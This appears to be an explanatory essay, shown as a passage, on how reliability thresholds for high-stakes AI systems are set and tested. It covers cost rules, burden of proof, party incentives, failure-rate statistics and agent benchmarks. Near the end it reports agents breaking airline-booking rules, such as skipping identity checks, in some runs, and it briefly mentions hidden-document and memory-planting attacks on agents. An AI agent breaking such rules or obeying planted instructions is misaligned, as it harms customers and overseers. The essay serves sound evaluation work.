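# Who decides when an AI system is reliable enough for a high-stakes use

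## Reliability, thresholds and the parties who judge them

AI systems drive taxis, read medical scans, compare faces in a crowd with police watchlists and help soldiers choose targets. All of these systems make mistakes, which can injure or kill someone or lead police to detain the wrong person. Someone therefore has to judge, before a system is used, whether its mistakes are rare enough. Sometimes a regulator, a public authority that can permit or forbid the use, does this against a written standard. Often the company that builds and sells the system (the vendor) or the organisation that uses it (the customer) decides instead, and the regulator gets involved late or not at all.

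These parties can reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, even when no one lies or miscalculates.

### Capability and reliability

A system's capability is what it can do at least some of the time, while its reliability is how consistently it does what a use requires. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency, gives the international definition, which says a reliable item must "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". In conversation, people tend to leave out the time interval and the conditions. The failure rate measures reliability as the share of uses, hours or miles in which the system fails in a way that somebody defined beforehand. The "given conditions" are the operating conditions, meaning the places, inputs, users and opponents for which the claim of reliability should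 hold.

A shopkeeper might photograph the stockroom every evening and have an AI model count the boxes and order what is missing. The same model may be able to explain tax law and write the ordering software, but *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in AI models on a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people find easy, including counting questions. Even a capable system that counts correctly on 97 evenings in 100 would place about eleven wrong orders a year. That may not bother the shopkeeper, but a similar error rate would be a serious concern for a hospital that wanted the model to count surgical sponges before the surgeon closes the wound. The hospital also couldn't assume the model would be right 97 percent of the time, because the objects, the lighting and the person holding the camera would all be different.

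*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) splits reliability into four dimensions, including consistency (whether repeated runs under identical conditions give the same result), robustness (whether performance declines gradually or collapses when conditions change) and predictability (whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy). All four are independent of raw capability. Better models may well fail less often, but nobody can infer a model's failure rate from its capability score.

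Failures do not always originate in the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong although no single part seems to have broken. Pan and colleagues therefore apply reliability claims to the whole deployed system, including the people in it, and consider a claim valid only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and comes with evidence. The affected parts need retesting whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

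### Four ways to state a threshold

A reliability threshold is how reliable a system must be before somebody allows a given use. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves the threshold to laws, industry norms and the organisations themselves. In practice, people state the threshold in one of four ways.

1. As an absolute failure rate, such as one dangerous failure in ten million hours. This is the clearest form and, for rare failures, the hardest to demonstrate, because the number of tests grows as the permitted rate shrinks.
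2. As a comparison with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. NIST warns that such baselines are difficult to set, since AI systems carry out different tasks from people and do them differently. There is also the matter of which people: an average driver and a sober, attentive one have very different records.
3. As a weighing of cost against benefit, where the permitted failure rate depends on what a success is worth and what a failure destroys.
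4. As compliance with a prescribed process. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), typically wants two successful controlled trials or one strong trial across several centres, as Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) note in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*. A process is easy to check. A vendor can also complete every step of a bad one and still sell a system that fails too often. For AI the process itself is unfinished: the standards bodies list ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* as a working draft.

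### The cost rule

Suppose each use of a system brings a benefit B, each failure causes a loss L, and the system fails with probability p. The average use is then worth B − pL, which is positive when

p < B / L

The simplest cost rule allows the use when the benefit per use (B) is greater than the probability of failure multiplied by the loss from a failure (L). If B = 10 and L = 100,000, the system must fail less than once in 10,000 uses on average.

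Suppose a company collects the whole benefit but bears only 1,000 of the loss, because the other 99,000 falls on people who will never manage to sue. Its threshold is 10 divided by 1,000, or one failure in 100. Suppose also that testing shows beyond dispute that the system fails once in 1,000 uses. Over a million uses, it fails a thousand times, so the company takes in 10 million and pays out 1 million, while society as a whole gains 10 million and loses 100 million. The company is right that the system is profitable, and its critics are right that it does ten times as much harm as good. Another year of testing would not bring them any closer, because they never disagreed about the failure rate. A liability rule that charged the company the full 100,000 per failure would, because it would lower the company's threshold to one in 10,000, the same as society's.

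Doctors have reasoned in a similar way for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) used the risks and benefits of a treatment to calculate the probabilities of disease at which a physician should withhold it, order a test or go ahead. One weakness of the rule is that somebody must assign a value to a death. Another is that it works with averages, so it treats a thousand separate accidents as equal to one disaster that does the same total harm, which few regulators or insurers would accept.

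It also assumes that the alternative to the system is nothing at all. Usually somebody is already doing the job. If the existing method fails with probability q and brings a benefit B₀, the new system is the better choice when

p < q + (B − B₀) / L

If clerks do the work, with the same benefit of 10, and fail once in 2,000 cases, the AI system only needs to fail less often than that, so the threshold is five times looser than before. If the clerks fail once in 100,000 cases, the threshold is ten times tighter than before. Savings barely change the threshold when failures are this expensive. If the clerks fail 50 times in 100,000 cases, a system that costs 2 less per use may fail only 52 times.

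In the looser case, clerks who fail once in 2,000 cases lose an average of 50 per case and bring in 10, so by the simple rule nobody should be doing this work. Comparing the machine with the clerks justifies using it only if the clerks would carry on without it. Anyone who wants an approval has a reason to compare the system with a bad alternative.

### Wrongful approval, wrongful refusal and the burden of proof

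Whoever applies a threshold can err by approving a system that does not meet it, or by refusing or delaying one that does. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, give an example of each error from medicine. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found a doubled rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist, in a controversial memorandum, put the deaths at 27,000 to 55,000. The example of delay is beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that reached American patients late. One critic estimated that the delay of a single beta-blocker caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible but note that it was not based on a rigorous method and that they know of no replication. This is partly due to the nature of the error, since nobody records which patients died because a drug was unavailable.

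A stricter test reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals, unless somebody pays for more testing. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug passes. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm from both errors, using US data on the burden of disease, and calculated which chance would minimize the expected harm. The result was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no existing therapy, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. These percentages describe how much doubt to tolerate in the evidence, not how often the product itself may fail. If their estimates are roughly right, a single standard of evidence for every use is far too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

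The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and therefore who loses when there is too little of it. Drug approval starts from the assumption that a new drug is no better than the existing ones, and the company has to overturn it. Other products can be sold until someone shows that they are dangerous. An AI system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 61 percent chance of passing 500 tests without a failure, so a perfect result on those tests cannot show whether a system's true failure rate is one in 10,000. A system with that result would be held back if the vendor had to prove it safe, but allowed if the regulator had to prove it dangerous. Evidence about rare failures is nearly always this thin, and the burden of proof then determines more or less by itself whether the system is used.

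### What each party knows and stands to lose

Vendors know the most about their own systems: how they trained them, which internal tests went badly, and what other customers complain about. They gain from every sale and usually bear only part of the loss, so they are likely to overstate reliability. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) uses a stylised example to show how such incentives affect a regulator's test. A drug trial costs $10 million and passes 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. Each company knows whether its drug works. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to lose $5 million by applying, so it stays away and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, companies with ineffective drugs can expect to earn $40 million by applying, so they all apply. With twenty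 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs are then ineffective, although the test has not changed. Cutting the pass rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5 percent deters these companies again.

However, Hossain and colleagues add that a demanding trial may deter firms with a good product if their market is too small to make the trial worth paying for. They count this as a wrongful refusal too. Real vendors are also less sure of their own products than the vendors in the example. When Carpenter and Ting allow for this uncertainty, the regulator can still deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard.

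Vendors sometimes have reasons to understate reliability. A modest claim gives a buyer less to cite in court and leaves the user responsible for checking the output. A contract may bring in little compared with the damage that one notorious failure would do to the vendor's reputation, which makes the vendor's own B/L tiny. A vendor with a long test record may favour a threshold that newer rivals cannot meet. A company that objects to a use on moral grounds may find it easier to say that the system is not reliable enough than to state its objection. In the dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, Anthropic, the vendor, argued that the technology was not ready. None of these motives makes a claim of low reliability false, but such a claim needs checking just as a claim of high reliability does.

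Customers know the conditions in which they will use an AI system, but NIST observes that developers frequently lack this information. It adds that organisations deploying a system may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. Each side therefore has only part of the information needed to estimate how often the system will fail. Customers have good reason to demand evidence of reliability before they buy. Once they have spent the money and retrained staff, admitting that the system fails too often means admitting a bad purchase, so it becomes tempting to blame the operator.

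Regulators mostly see what applicants send them. They gain nothing from a good approval and are blamed for a bad one, which should make them cautious. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, argues that a bad drug leads to suffering, complaints and lawsuits, so the error tends to get corrected, while a good drug that never arrives leaves no such evidence of a mistake. But regulators can also face criticism for delay. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a review deadline approaches, and that "reputation turns out to be a very big incentive for agencies".

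Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models well-meaning officials who make decisions to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden. The usual rival theory is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Leaver's data on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in US states fit this model and not capture. In states where commissioners had longer terms, they reviewed prices more often and households paid lower bills. On this view, a regulator leans towards whichever error draws less criticism. That will often be refusing a product that should be approved, but not when a well-organised group is waiting for it.

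Independent testers may misreport an AI system's reliability if the company being tested pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had an independent agency repeat the measurements and found that 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

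The researchers and the state regulator changed the audit terms for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, rechecked about a fifth of the readings without notice and, in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. False passes fell by 80 percent, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both sets of terms at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the terms rather than the choice of auditors. The experiment cannot show which of the changes caused the improvement. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because an inspector can measure a chimney again two weeks later, but checking a claim of one failure in 100,000 uses requires a great many uses.

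Insurers ought to be good judges of reliability, since they lose money when they underestimate a failure rate. But they work from past claims, and AI has produced few. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) adds that one badly calibrated vision system on a production line can pass a whole run of defective products, turning a single fault into thousands of identical claims. Since January 2026, the body that drafts standard US liability policies has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen more and more insurers file to use them. The head of Marsh, a broker that earns money by arranging insurance, objected that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and said claims had been very limited so far, according to *Broad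 AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). An exclusion therefore mostly means that the insurer cannot tell how often a system fails, and is poor evidence that it fails often. It also removes a party that would have had a financial reason to judge the system's reliability correctly.

The people exposed to failure are not always the users, as NIST points out. They bear most of the loss from a failure (L) and usually know least about its probability (p). Pedestrians and people on a watchlist generally have little to gain from a looser threshold, so they can be expected to want the strictest one available. Patients may have more to gain from a looser one, because they may also be waiting for the benefit. Patient groups and consumer safety groups both represent people whom a wrong decision could kill, but Carpenter and Ting note that patient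 groups tend to favour quick approval, while consumer safety groups favour slow approval.

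## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

All of these parties care about p, the probability that a system fails. The obvious way to measure it is to run the system many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is often zero. As the earlier example of 500 tests showed, a count of zero may not distinguish a good system from one that fails ten times as often. It does rule out much worse systems, because they would almost certainly have failed at least once during the tests.

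### The zero-failure bound

A system that fails with probability p gets through one use with probability 1 − p, and through n independent uses with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses n so that a system with a failure rate of p would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. A tester who runs n tests without a failure can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

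If the system fails once during the test, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

The bound then rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
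| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.7 billion hours (542,000 years) |

The tester must choose a row and a column before starting. Suppose a vendor plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and continues to 4,742. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 percent to 7.6 percent.

The 95 percent is the chance that a system at the limit would fail this test. It is easy to misread as the chance that a system which passed is good enough. That chance depends on how many bad systems vendors submit, as it did with the ineffective drugs in the previous section. Good systems can also fail the test. One that fails only once in 10,000 uses, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 tests.

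### Failure rates too low to test

The last row of the table is roughly the target for critical aircraft systems. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether engineers could avoid such a wait in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

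Engineers could try to shorten testing by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

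Another approach is to run three separately written programs and take the majority answer. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. Testers also can't confirm independence at the low failure rates that matter. If the versions failed together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal it. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents running on the same model also tended to fail together, so a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first.

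Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the program, t hours without a failure justify only 50% confidence that it will run another t hours without one. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the program is that reliable. Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

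*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does this calculation for self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3/p comes to 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and this would show only that they are no worse than the average driver. If the cars actually caused 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating that they are better.

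In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the report cites neither of the 1993 papers. Another message contains a more practical objection, that the report considers only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in about five months. This is correct, but a fleet that large normally consists of cars that customers have already bought, so the evidence would arrive after the decision to sell them.

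Littlewood and Strigini mention a way to avoid needing such low failure rates. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Testers can check a claim of one in 10,000 with about 30,000 trials, but the plant is only as safe as intended if the software and the backup do not fail on the same occasion. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure failure rates because they may miss opportunities to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard, though he accepts that measurement is not always practical.

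### What the bound takes for granted

The formula multiplies the probabilities of passing each test, which is correct only if the tests are independent. Suppose 3,000 tests of a car consist of 100 drives with 30 junctions each, and the weather on each drive determines whether the car handles all 30 junctions or none. The tester then has only 100 independent results, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to about 3 in 100. This is an extreme case, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives realistic reasons for failures to cluster. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a series of mistakes, and a first error can corrupt a program's internal state. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) points out that even small departures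 from independence can have a significant effect.

Pan and colleagues studied Californian records from 2017 to 2019 of how often test cars left autonomous mode, and found signs that these events were not independent. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. Once they allowed for the extra variance, Waymo's apparent improvement over the two years could not be distinguished from chance.

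The tests must also resemble actual use. A system might fail once in 10,000 easy cases and once in 100 hard ones. If hard cases make up 1 percent of the tests but 10 percent of real use, the system fails about twice in 10,000 tests and eleven times in 10,000 uses. More tests with the same mixture would not reveal the difference. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reliability of the same operating system differed greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

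An attacker makes the mismatch much worse. If one input in a million causes a failure, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. The failure rate under attack depends on how hard the input is to find, which 3/n does not measure. Pan and colleagues list attacks that AI agents face, such as instructions hidden in documents and false entries planted in an agent's memory. Testers can imitate attackers, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers did not succeed in the time they had.

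Finally, someone has to recognise the failures. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, it may have prevented one or reacted to a shadow. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records that count a monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

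### Updates and retraining

Strictly speaking, the bound applies only to the version tested, and even a repair can make a system worse. Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Engineers can sometimes show which functions a change to conventional software affects, but this is much harder with a neural network, because retraining may alter most of its parameters at once.

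*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a better average can hide new failures on cases the previous version handled. A retrained model may fail on five cases in 10,000 instead of ten, but all five may be new to users who have learnt to watch for the old ten.

Small losses can also accumulate. If a vendor accepts any update that lowers the success rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points, twenty updates can lower it by 2 points even if each one passes the check. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes comparing every update with a fixed reference version and running a separate test before replacing the reference.

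Frequent updates also make test results less reliable. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for fresh evidence or a statistical correction when developers repeatedly use feedback from the same tests, because they may otherwise fit the system to those tests. Even with fresh tests, if ten unacceptable updates each have an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass.

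Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) observe in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that discarding all earlier evidence after every change would be wasteful, but that the usual alternative so far has been to keep all of it. A middle course requires a way to combine test results with other knowledge.

### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is how probable the assessor considers each possible failure rate before the test, and revises it using the results. The prior can draw on evidence such as a careful development process or the record of earlier products. But when there are few failures to observe, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate.

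In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some goal ε. The calculation then uses whichever compatible prior gives the lowest confidence after the test. In the analysis by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the worst case after a clean test has only two possibilities. Either the system just meets the goal, or it fails very slightly more often than the limit p, where testing is least likely to expose it. If θ is the confidence that the system meets the goal before the test, and c is the confidence that it meets the limit after n miles without a failure, then approximately

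c / (1 − c) = θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles. The limit is the death rate of American drivers, and the goal is a car 100 times safer. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to slightly more than double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, considerably more than the original 275 million.

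The reduction in testing therefore comes from believing, before any road test, that the car is probably 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues think that engineers could justify that belief with a simple backup system that uses no machine learning and is easier to verify. But Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong", and does not attribute this to bad intent. A vendor's track record also helps less than one might expect. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed ten times out of ten should still allow a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Here, each success would have to be a car that had proved to be 100 times safer than a human driver.

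A death during testing also raises the required mileage more under this method. To support a claim of about four deaths per billion miles after one death, the 4.7/n rule requires 1.15 billion miles, while conservative Bayesian inference requires 3.9 billion, even with the 90 percent prior. In some cases testing cannot help at all. Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent and begins with too little confidence in the system, a long run without failures will eventually lower that confidence.

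The same approach can estimate how much testing an update needs. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is only 99 percent confident of that, it needs about 19 million miles. At 80 percent confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The 20 percent doubt adds so many miles because, in the worst case, a new version that is less safe than the old one has a failure rate just above the limit.

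These figures also apply to an unchanged car in a new city. In a change-of-season example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones.

### Simulation, accelerated tests and minor failures

Simulation can supply almost any number of miles. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, over 36 times the 275 million. Anyone who counts simulated miles as evidence must assume that simulated pedestrians, rain and sensor faults behave like real ones, and that the designers included the situations in which the car would fail.

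Accelerated testing concentrates on difficult conditions. Suppose a car fails only at icy junctions, and it meets one every 10,000 miles. About 3,000 clean tests at icy junctions would show that it fails at fewer than one in 1,000 of them, which is less than once in 10 million miles overall. Ordinary driving would take 30 million miles to show the same. But the tester must know where the failures occur and how common those places are. Mechanical engineers can often find a weakness by increasing the load, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails because of "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", so software testers may have no equivalent of load to increase.

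Some systems can run faster in a test than in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and processes each test input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Flight control software already handles about ten inputs a second in use, so testing it at that speed saves no time. An AI system that reads a few medical scans a day could be tested much faster than it is used, provided that somebody can establish the right answer for millions of test scans.

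Minor failures take less driving to measure than deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's method, it takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that a self-driving car matches human drivers on those measures. Inferring its death rate from its injury or crash rate means assuming that its crashes are as deadly as people's. American drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but many of their worst crashes involve alcohol, which does not affect a computer. A self-driving car could have far fewer small collisions and still kill as many people if its rare mistakes happened at high speed. Zhao and colleagues also argue against basing safety decisions directly on a falling rate of takeovers by human drivers.

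### Staged deployment

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can resolve uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. A common compromise is to start with a few vehicles and add more as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version, "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about the next, and that prediction limits how much driving the operator allows.

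Under Littlewood and Strigini's even-bet rule, an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t miles without a failure can expect one in the next s miles with probability s/(t + s). That chance is about 9 percent per stage if each stage adds a tenth of all the miles driven so far, and 50 percent if each stage doubles the total. Strong prior evidence of reliability lowers both figures.

Staged deployment works only if the early streets and customers resemble the later ones, and if updates between stages do not invalidate the earlier safety record. It also exposes the public to the system before anyone has shown that it is safe enough, so the failures it is meant to detect must be tolerable. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot projects in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. Somebody must also be willing to stop the expansion after a failure, even though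 the operator may already have paid for more cars.

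## What AI evaluations show about reliability

Unlike the tests in the previous section, published tests of AI models rarely run one system thousands of times in the conditions where people will use it. Most report the share of tasks that a model gets right on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Pan and colleagues regard this average as a measure of capability only, because it doesn't show whether the model would succeed at the same task again.

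### Two agents that both score 90 percent

Suppose an airline tests two AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and both score 90 percent. The first has a 90 percent chance of success each time it tries any task, so its chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row is only 43 percent (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). The second always succeeds at nine out of ten tasks and always fails at the other, so its chance of succeeding at a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is 90 percent.

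The second agent is easier to work with, because staff can find out which task it fails and do that one themselves. Until they find it, they are no better off than with the first agent, because eight tasks picked independently at random would all succeed 43 percent of the time with either one.

Researchers distinguish the two agents by scoring repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. With eight attempts, the first agent has a pass@8 of almost 100 percent and a pass^8 of 43 percent, while the second scores 90 percent on both. A programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works may care only about pass@k. Pass^k is more useful when nobody checks the output before it takes effect.

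### Twelve measures of reliability

The most detailed attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. People typically get more than 90 percent of them right. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 tasks in which an agent changes airline bookings and pays refunds.

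Researchers ran each task five times. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated faults and altered data formats, and asked each model afterwards how confident it was in its result. These tests produced twelve measures in four groups.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same |
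| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users reword a request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how harmful the violations are |

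The safety measures partly make up for a gap in how τ-bench defines success. The benchmark compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one, so an agent that changes the right booking without checking the customer's identity still passes. GAIA accepts only an answer that matches the stored one, so an agent that admits it can't find the answer gets no more credit than one that makes something up. Pan and colleagues would count the admission as reliable behaviour.

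In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy averaged over two benchmarks ranges from 16.7 to 80 percent, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid progress in capability.

On the airline tasks, accuracy improved more than the consistency of outcomes between two OpenAI models released four months apart. Accuracy rose from 60.3 percent in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5 percent in its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, while the score for repeating the same outcome rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of task. The newer model's overall consistency was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5*.

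The agents handled broken tools well but handled changes in wording less well. When the researchers reworded the instructions as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations, the top-ranked agent kept only about 84 percent of its accuracy. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but they have not consistently improved at identifying which tasks they got wrong. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures. This undermines the common safeguard of letting the system handle the cases it is sure about and sending the rest to a person.

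In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 models. The newest came out in May, so it is unknown whether the gap on these measures has narrowed in later models.

### Why an agent that always fails can score 1

For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1.

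The formula gives different consistency scores to the two agents from the start of this section. The agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task scores 0.64, and the one that always fails the same single task scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues want the scores to differ because failures that always occur on the same tasks are easier to find and work around than random ones.

It also puts the least accurate of the 15 agents, which fails five tasks in six, fifth for outcome consistency. An agent that refused every request and gave its confidence as zero would get perfect scores for outcome consistency and predictability, though it would be completely unreliable by the ordinary definition of reliability. Pass^k avoids this problem because an agent that always fails scores zero.

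Five runs is also a small sample. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it can't succeed in exactly half of five runs, and it averages 0.2. An earlier version of the formula made scores too low instead, giving 0 to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. The researchers corrected this after four readers pointed it out.

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Within consistency, getting the same outcome each time counts as much as using a similar amount of computing, and each makes up a ninth of the overall score. A company worried about its computing bill might accept that weighting, but a hospital would not. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are subjective and suggest that users change them or look at the separate measures.

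They leave safety out of the average because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their separate safety score can also understate how often a model breaks rules. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about 6 percent of its airline runs but had a safety score of 0.96, because the score multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity. An older AI model judged what counted as a violation, and it may have made mistakes.

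These choices weaken the claim that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. The least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness, since an agent that rarely succeeds has little accuracy to lose, and this left later models little room to improve. Robustness and accuracy scores also measure different things, so a rise in one is hard to compare with a rise in the other. The substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k, which the researchers found in every model, is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the weights. The researchers called the findings tentative in *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study.

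They also argue that reliability needs separate measurement unless a model is perfect, because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This is their reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would stop failing.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

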